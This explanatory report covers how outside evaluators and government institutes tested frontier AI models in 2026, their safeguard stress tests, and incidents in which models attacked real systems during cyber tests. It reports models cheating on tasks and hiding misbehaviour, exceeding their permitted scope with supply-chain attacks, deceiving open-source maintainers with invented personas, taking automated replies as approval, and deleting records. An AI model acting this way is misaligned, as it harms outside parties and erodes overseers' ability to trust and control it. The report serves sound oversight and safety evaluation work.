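The estimate moves so much because a few long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50 per cent. For example, Tarn 4 might pass four out of five eight-hour tasks, each time by finding the hidden answer. If those four count as failures, the curve crosses 50 per cent well before eight hours. If they count as successes, it may cross far beyond the longest task anyone has timed. Discarding them leaves only one eight-hour task to determine the curve's position.

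None of these choices gives the model's true ability. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so marking the attempt as a failure can underestimate its time horizon. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it did not do. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but this ranking depends on METR's scoring rule.

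Cheating had mattered much less for earlier OpenAI models:

| Model | Horizon if cheating earns no credit | Horizon if cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | About 6 hours | About 13 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 11.3 hours | Over 270 hours |

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR's own main test therefore contributed little to the conclusion.

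OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved and tried to conceal it. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported them, because the company would probably notice worse behaviour too. But METR would not necessarily be reassured if a future model appeared to misbehave less, since it might only have become better at avoiding detection. METR considers it impossible to tell in an ordinary test before release whether a model is behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour better, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

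### Reviewing Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes a report arguing that the risk from a model is low, and METR then reviews whether the evidence supports that argument.

METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic defined sabotage as autonomous, misaligned actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A model might put hidden weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of its successors. In August 2025, METR received an unredacted draft, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests. It also sent Anthropic the assurance checklist and asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could look for contradictions. By the time the review came out in October, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with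 the answers.

Anthropic had indicated in one of its answers that training put only negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. A benchmark probably would not have revealed the mistake, because it concerned how Anthropic had trained the models.

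METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was low, but it thought Opus 4 could in theory follow harmful aims almost by instinct, without stating them in its reasoning. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems, while the published version listed three, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report. METR also compared the full report with the public version, which readers cannot do, and found the redactions justified.

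In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had more doubts about Anthropic's argument. It said that Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios that the model could probably recognise as tests. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so the assessment might have missed more. It was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

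METR's next review covered the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research, and it was the most critical of the three. Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. But five had initially given answers that suggested otherwise. Anthropic asked them to clarify, and one never directly answered the question.

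The survey had other weaknesses, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%", so someone who saw a 40 per cent chance would have given the same answer as someone who saw none. Employees learned from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic also had not considered that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose the direction of that research.

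METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field of research during months of public use. A simple pass or fail would not have shown that METR relied on evidence from outside the report.

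METR finished all three reviews after the models were on sale, which limits their value as pre-release audits. It wrote in March that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An auditor working before the release would not have had that evidence. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of either 2026 review, but did not.

### What a test before release can show

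A test shows what a model did under particular conditions. To learn what the model could do, evaluators have to draw out its best performance, which depends heavily on the harness, the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of its work and retry failed steps. Performance can also depend on the budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. OpenAI's guidelines *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) give an example from the British AI Security Institute. When the institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance on a cyberattack exercise improved by up to 59 per cent. It was still rising at the largest budget, so the score was only a lower limit on what the model could do.

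A model does not always perform best in its developer's own harness. METR tried Codex-Max in OpenAI's Codex harness and got a preliminary time horizon of less than an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own harness. OpenAI now asks evaluators of dangerous capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, because many people will use the model that way. METR's result suggests that evaluators should also test in other harnesses.

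Faulty tasks can also make a model seem less capable than it is. METR found seven unfair or broken tasks in its suite, and removing them raised Codex-Max's time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, which was well within the original margin of error. Evaluators find such faults only if they examine the failures one by one.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR expected that Codex-Max could easily tell when it was being tested. METR examined 81 records of the model's reasoning and found no sign that it had considered doing badly on purpose. But the AI monitor used for most of these records had caught only 79 per cent of artificial examples in an earlier trial, and METR called its own evidence weak.

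Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead OpenAI to delete some of the model's knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52 per cent of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in a version without the threat. The high scores are reassuring about the model's behaviour in this test, but they do not show how it would behave if it believed nobody was checking.

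Success in a test often fails to carry over to real work. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment, than on other tasks that took people just as long. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR also had an AI agent attempt some of the tasks from that trial. Its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review.

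Alex Mallen and Anka Reuel see these problems as a limit on the whole field. If results don't generalise far beyond the test settings, as Mallen fears, running more tests of the same kind does not help much. Evaluators would learn more about how a model behaves in tests, but little about how it behaves when users give it tools, documents and goals that no evaluator thought of. A model that recognises tests makes this worse, because the conditions that make an experiment controlled may also reveal that it is a test.

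Reuel thinks the problem grows as AI advances. She told NPR that moving from testing a model to testing a system, and then to testing several agents together, adds more sources of variation at each step, and she called it "a mess". The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation supports her view, since METR believes that even the exact wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, goes further, writing that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching.

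Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, replied that test results are still among the best evidence available about the safety of AI models. He said whether they are sufficient depends on how powerful a model is, what people use it for and who has access to it. Mallen himself thinks evaluations have produced at least one important finding. He said there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game their tasks, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task.

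METR leaves a wide margin for error. Models usually do worse in real work than in its tests, so it treats a test score as a rough upper limit and asks whether even that would be dangerous. This argument was strong for GPT-5, whose time horizon of about two hours was far below the 20 hours that METR later judged still too short to be dangerous. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the confidence interval for its time horizon reaches 40 hours even under METR's strictest scoring.

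OpenAI's guidelines address some of these objections by limiting what evaluators should claim. An evaluator should say whether a test measures a model's greatest ability, compares models under equal conditions or checks how well safeguards resist attack, because each purpose needs a different set-up. METR's time horizon, for instance, suits comparisons because METR uses the same tasks and scoring for each model. A test of greatest ability should use the strongest harness and budget that a capable user could reasonably employ. A test of safeguards should match the skill and resources of a realistic attacker.

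OpenAI also wants evaluators to report how they checked for cheating, refusals, faulty tasks, deliberate underperformance, and answers the model had already seen in training. Where possible, it wants them to report the expected cost per success as well as the success rate. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten and each attempt costs $20, an attacker can expect to pay about $200 for a success, which may be cheap relative to the harm that success could do.

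Reports written this way would help readers judge how far a result might apply outside the test, but would not remove Mallen's doubt that it applies at all. The guidelines leave open how outsiders should test whether a model is misaligned, and they set no minimum testing period, although better elicitation takes time. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. When the non-profit SecureBio tested the biological capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model before its release in 2026, it had agreed to five business days and received four, according to NPR.

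## Tests by government institutes in Britain and the United States

Judging a dangerous model takes some secret knowledge that private evaluators such as METR cannot normally see. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models. By February 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun testing models before release. Its American counterpart signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

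### Agreements and expertise

Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements with developers. In April 2024 they agreed to test models together, and by the end of that year they had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to AISI's blog. AISI signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a collaboration with Microsoft on dangerous abilities and safeguards in May 2026. The same week, CAISI announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). CAISI's pre-release tests focus on national security risks, including hacking and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

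Governments treat the testing as security work because it covers subjects such as chemical weapons and hacking. To judge whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and a public test that listed those steps would help people trying to make one. Governments also employ specialists in defending networks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, helped AISI review the design of its hardest hacking test.

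Secrecy also keeps a test useful, because models can learn the answers to widely distributed questions. CAISI worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale keeps the data away from models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 leading models, and the best answered correctly about 67 per cent of the time. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

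Neither institute sells a model or profits from a launch. But both depend on developers for access, as METR does.

### A network attack in 32 steps

AISI measures hacking ability partly with 95 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application or breaking a piece of cryptography. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6 per cent and the older GPT-5.4 52.4 per cent.

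A real intruder has to combine many such skills, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. A range called "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company's network. AISI planted a route through the network, and a run counts as complete only if the model reaches the end.

Small weaknesses matter more when a task has many steps. A model with a 95 per cent chance of getting each step right and no second tries would complete all 32 steps in only 19 per cent of runs (0.95^32 ≈ 0.19). Raising its chance at each step to 98.4 per cent would increase that to 60 per cent. Real models can retry a failed step, but the arithmetic shows how a modest gain in skill can produce a sudden jump in the completion rate on a range.

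In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, which Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to finish. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish it.

| Model | First result | Result in the May update |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 runs | 6 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |

The May figures are less certain than the earlier ones. Tech Jacks Solutions published them in *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* but could not check them against AISI's own page. Ten runs are also too few for a close comparison. If Mythos Preview's true success rate had stayed the same, its nine successes would still be divided between the two tests at least as unevenly as six and three about 37 per cent of the time. The table shows that both models could sometimes finish the range, but it does not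 establish which was better, or that either improved between the two tests.

### From a success rate to a release decision

Suppose Tarn 4, the imaginary model from earlier, finishes The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs with its safeguards off. Tarn would then know that the model has a serious capability for its safeguards to block, though one success would have been enough to show this. An attacker who could make five independent attempts at the same success rate would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, although on a real network each failure might alert the defenders.

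A model's failure at a task can be harder to interpret than its success. A model that succeeds in 20 per cent of runs has about a one in ten chance of failing ten in a row. A small token budget can also hide a model's ability. Cheating can inflate scores, and AISI found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Tarn could not use a result obtained with the safeguards off to judge what its customers could do with the model. The result also would not show how much the model adds to what a skilled human attacker can already do. AISI describes The Last Ones as a small, weakly defended network, so the result provides little evidence about well-protected companies.

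AISI addressed that last weakness with a harder range called Zero Energy, which took five months to build. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with three separately managed groups of Windows computers, strong security controls and no planted attack route. The model starts without login credentials and has to recover the stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password.

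AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December it reported that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were not cut short by a technical fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. That price would deter few attackers.

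This result is much clearer than the one from The Last Ones, but a mistake in the set-up made the attack easier. A wrongly configured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature for technical reasons, and no human defenders were watching. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

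AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but the public learned the result two weeks after OpenAI released the model, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. OpenAI replied that it had released the model with stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests. AISI's test measured the model's ability without those safeguards, so it could not confirm that they were adequate.

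### Attacks nobody asked for: the GPT-6 Astra test

A range shows whether a model can carry out an attack it has been told to make. AISI also wanted to know whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its instructions, because in July agents in one of AISI's cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

AISI tested Astra before its public release, in a simulation isolated from live systems and with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. It gave the model a security exercise with a limited scope and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people build into their own products. Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks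 despite being told not to* (2026).

Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. When accurate security reviews could have exposed an attack, it used fake accounts to argue against them. AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

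Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, so the 29.2 per cent partly reflects how AISI handled these requests. The rate also depends on skill, because a less capable model might have started the same attack and failed to finish it. Astra's higher rate therefore does not prove that it was more willing to break the rules.

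OpenAI's safety overview for the model was more favourable overall, reporting that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in the company's own alignment tests. In one simulation, OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The two findings are compatible because a model can behave better across a broad mix of tasks and worse in a situation designed to provoke one particular failure. AISI said that knowledge of earlier incidents had helped it find such failures, but that it could not be sure of spotting entirely new ones.

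To turn AISI's rate into an estimate of risk, a developer would need at least two more numbers. Suppose Tarn 4 had the same rate, one in 10,000 of its tasks offered an opening for such an attack, and Tarn's safeguards missed one attack in 100:

0.0001 × 0.292 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0000003

Tarn could then expect about three successful attacks in every ten million tasks. If the safeguards missed half the attacks, it could expect about 146. AISI measured only the middle number, which may not hold outside a simulation because Astra may have behaved differently when it detected signs that its surroundings were artificial.

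OpenAI made the release decision itself. In *Path to Astra*, it concluded that the model had reached the "Critical" cyber level in OpenAI's safety policy. It cited other evidence for this, including an attack that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the computer. The company required safeguards against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. AISI published its account on 28 September, 25 days after the date on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

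### Testing OpenAI's safeguards

The institutes have had more direct influence when they attacked a developer's safeguards and reported the weaknesses privately. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the main public source on two such exercises that year.

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and use websites for its user. CAISI received early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version. Its testers found two software flaws that at first seemed useless because other protections blocked them. They combined the flaws with agent hijacking, an attack that uses planted instructions to control what the model does. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the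 problem within one business day.

This attack required weaknesses in both the software and the model, so a test of the model alone or a conventional penetration test would probably have missed it. But CAISI found it after the product's release, so early access had not been enough to protect the first users.

AISI started earlier and worked for longer, trying to defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without some of their restrictions, and the reasoning of the AI monitors used to detect dangerous requests. OpenAI also turned off selected protections so that AISI could test others separately. AISI met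 OpenAI's staff about once a week.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI retrained some classifiers, changed how it enforced its policies and closed gaps that let harmful material through unchecked. AISI concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. By the end, an attacker needed sophisticated techniques and would set off many warnings while developing them, which would probably lead to a ban. OpenAI had switched off account bans for AISI's testers. This made their search faster, but some of the flaws they found would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to discover.

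The time testers at the AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They could still bypass some protection in every system they tested.

### The American order: scrapped in May, signed in June

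President Trump dropped one version of an order on government access to AI models before release and signed another, which is why reports from 2026 seem to disagree about whether he withdrew or issued it. He scrapped the first version in late May, on the day he was due to sign it, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China, according to CIO Dive. On 2 June he signed a reduced version, Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

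The order directed agencies to create a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
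- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose the partners who get early access.

The draft that Trump rejected allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes the new period as 30 days of access before public release, but the period comes before release to trusted partners, who may use the model for some time before the public does. The order also states that nothing in its section on testing authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release.

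The White House finished the framework by its August deadline, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). It had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check how the scheme was supposed to work.

CAISI's place in this arrangement is unclear. The order gives the NSA the decision about covered models and gives CAISI's parent body only a consulting role, although Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the new assessments may build on CAISI's. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. By November the institute had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an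 eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

### Should governments do the testing?

Critics who say too little is published have a strong case in the United States. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press. In October the institute helped the NSA and another agency issue ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, but such guidance gives customers no information about a particular model.

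Governments have good reason to keep some details of an attack secret, but AISI's reports show that they can still publish the result, the test conditions and the main limitations. AISI's published findings on Astra were also less favorable than OpenAI's overall assessment, which suggests that a government tester can cooperate with a company without just repeating its view.

Hatheway argues that a review run by intelligence agencies and shaped by the industry would be no better than relying on company executives. She would prefer a network of independent institutes at universities and non-profits, which would also examine privacy and the reliability of information. Other critics told the Associated Press that closer ties between CAISI and the White House could lead officials to alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Supporters replied that these ties might bring the institute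 more influence and money.

The British experience supports part of each argument. The NCSC's expertise made Zero Energy more realistic, and the agency used the result to tell organisations what to fix. AISI also studies AI's effects on voters and its powers of persuasion, so government work can extend beyond weapons and hacking. CAISI nevertheless remains open to political pressure. An institute that depends on the White House for its standing could find it difficult to publish a result that embarrasses the administration or a favoured company.

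Another weakness is that access is voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can decline. OpenAI argues that continuing cooperation can achieve more than a single test before launch, and its work with AISI supports that claim for a willing company. TechTarget, however, describes the American scheme as "voluntary on paper" and suggests that companies with government contracts may have to take part in practice. That pressure would be weakest on a developer that does not need government business.

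Hatheway's most serious objection is that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. CAISI got ChatGPT Agent fixed without legal power, but the fault was well defined and OpenAI could repair it in a day. A tendency to attack unauthorised targets is much harder to repair, and a developer may have to choose between delaying a profitable model and relying on other safeguards. The government can only advise on that choice. Trump's new AI task force is due to consider whether developers should have a legal duty to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a duty would give the government more information about what had gone wrong, but it would not let either institute stop a release.

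## Cyber evaluations of 2026 that reached real systems

A hacking test is safe only if the model attacks no computers other than those the evaluator set up. In 2026, models also attacked real organisations during tests run by two outside evaluators, the Israeli company Irregular and Britain's AISI. The models broke in during Irregular's tests, but the most serious attempts during AISI's tests failed.

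### Irregular's open connection

Irregular tests unreleased models for several leading developers. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden information, the flag. The instructions for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models wrongly stated that they had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the test machines online, and neither company knew.

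On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its own tests and entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic, two days later, to begin searching 141,006 of its test runs for similar incidents. By 24 July it had found three in Irregular's environment, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, according to OpenAI (2026), and informed Google at about the same time.

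| Developer and model | When it happened | What the model entered | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Systems of third parties | September |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | April to July | A company with the same name as the fictional target | 30 July |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | April to July | A security company | 30 July |
| Anthropic, internal research model | April to July | A company's internet-facing application | 30 July |
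| OpenAI, model not named | Not stated | A website with the same name as the fictional target | 4 August |
| Google, a version of Gemini | May | Three companies | 18 September |

Meta disclosed a similar incident in Irregular's tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. The number of victims is uncertain because models from several developers attacked the same company. Irregular had invented a name for a fictional target without noticing that a real website already used it.

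Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage that Anthropic found in July. In four runs it took credentials from the company with the matching name and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to the security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic got in touch with two of the first three victims before it published its account, and neither had noticed anything.

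Irregular had not noticed either, although the earliest known break-in was six months old by then. Such events are rare and hard to spot. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so an evaluator that ran 5,000 simulations for each of ten models could expect about two. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the break-ins usually came late in a simulation, often after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are also full of attacks that the model is supposed to make, so ordinary security software raises alarms constantly.

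### How many incidents, and who disclosed them

In an account published on 14 August, Irregular traced the problem to a single evaluation scenario and said that all the later disclosures concerned the same underlying issue as Anthropic's first. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents came from a different scenario. The matching name explains the attacks on one company, but not the malicious package or the break-in by the research model. A single fault, the open connection, may well underlie all the incidents, but it led to several separate break-ins.

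Irregular also gave no total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused it of "marketing spin" and of making several compromises sound like one, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

The public learned about Google's case last. Irregular said in August that it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google had not yet done so. Google confirmed the break-ins only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google said that it had informed the three companies and federal authorities, that Gemini had disconnected once it identified the systems as real, and that there was no damage. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for weaknesses and report them. The comparison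 is weak because a company that offers a bounty has invited researchers to look.

A contractor bound by confidentiality agreements has little freedom to warn the public before its clients do. AISI, which has no paying clients, publicly disclosed its own incident a week after discovering it.

### Was it the set-up or the models?

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mostly blaming the test set-up rather than the models' conduct. The models had been told that everything around them was simulated, and they treated what they found as simulated. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three, the internal research model, stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real.

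By September Anthropic had changed its view. Its researchers restarted the models from different points in the recorded runs, sometimes after editing the evidence the models saw, to test whether they would act differently. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

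Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It also admitted that what Claude had written did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30 per cent rate may be a poor guide to how they would act on a real network.

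The September assessment also corrected the count. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of runs that turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting records for METR, which had agreed to investigate. They included the January incident, in which Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

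### AISI's runs of 25 to 28 July

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an older one. It deliberately left the test machines connected to the internet so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of these runs.

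Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. This difference is less informative because the runs were not independent. Each run had its own virtual machine, but one run could still influence the next through the open internet. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Sol used an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

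In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to argue for accepting it. A human maintainer rejected the code. Mythos 5 also sent messages and files to real people to get them to run its code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because somebody was alert.

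The agents were told more about their limits than the agents in Irregular's tests. According to OpenAI, their instructions listed the simulated networks to attack and named several systems as out of bounds. But the instructions did not explain what the agents could use the internet for, or tell them not to deceive people. AISI had thought such warnings unnecessary for models with alignment training.

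In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but this explains only part of what happened, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed.

AISI discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, three days after it began, when its security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network. It stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself.

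### Why evaluators accept the danger

Evaluators could have avoided both incidents by cutting the connection and leaving the safeguards on. According to Anthropic, the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour in Irregular's tests. But with the safeguards on, the tests could not have measured the models' full abilities.

Irregular says that realistic tests sometimes need internet access, because real attackers use it. One of its scenarios tests whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. A model that cannot look anything up or fetch a tool may fail for reasons that would not stop a real thief, and the developer may then release it with safeguards that are too weak.

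Strict instructions can also lower a model's score. A model that obeys an instruction to stay within certain networks might not use all its abilities, and a criminal would not give it that instruction. Evaluators can reduce this effect by making sure the task can be solved entirely within the permitted networks.

A more realistic simulation improves the measurement, but makes it harder for a model to recognise a real system if the isolation fails. Test networks commonly include lifelike details, so a convincing target gives a model little reason to conclude that it has left the exercise. Mythos 5 treated the calendar date, 2026, as evidence that someone had staged its surroundings.

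An evaluator can also simulate the wider internet, as AISI did in its later test of GPT-6 Astra, so that an attack outside the permitted scope does not reach real systems. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* reports that the writer Ava Callegari proposes testing agents in stages. Evaluators would begin with simulated networks, then add approved destinations and decoy data, and allow contact with outside systems only in exceptional cases.

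### Evaluators as targets for theft

An evaluator is an attractive target for theft because it may hold credentials for unreleased models or for versions without safeguards. METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own, in March and May.

In March a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. The researcher had written the software largely with AI, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login, leaving the server open to anyone for several days. An intruder stole a key for using publicly available models and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often produce heavy traffic and strange errors. The models' developer had also donated the credits, so no bill arrived, and the key had no spending limit.

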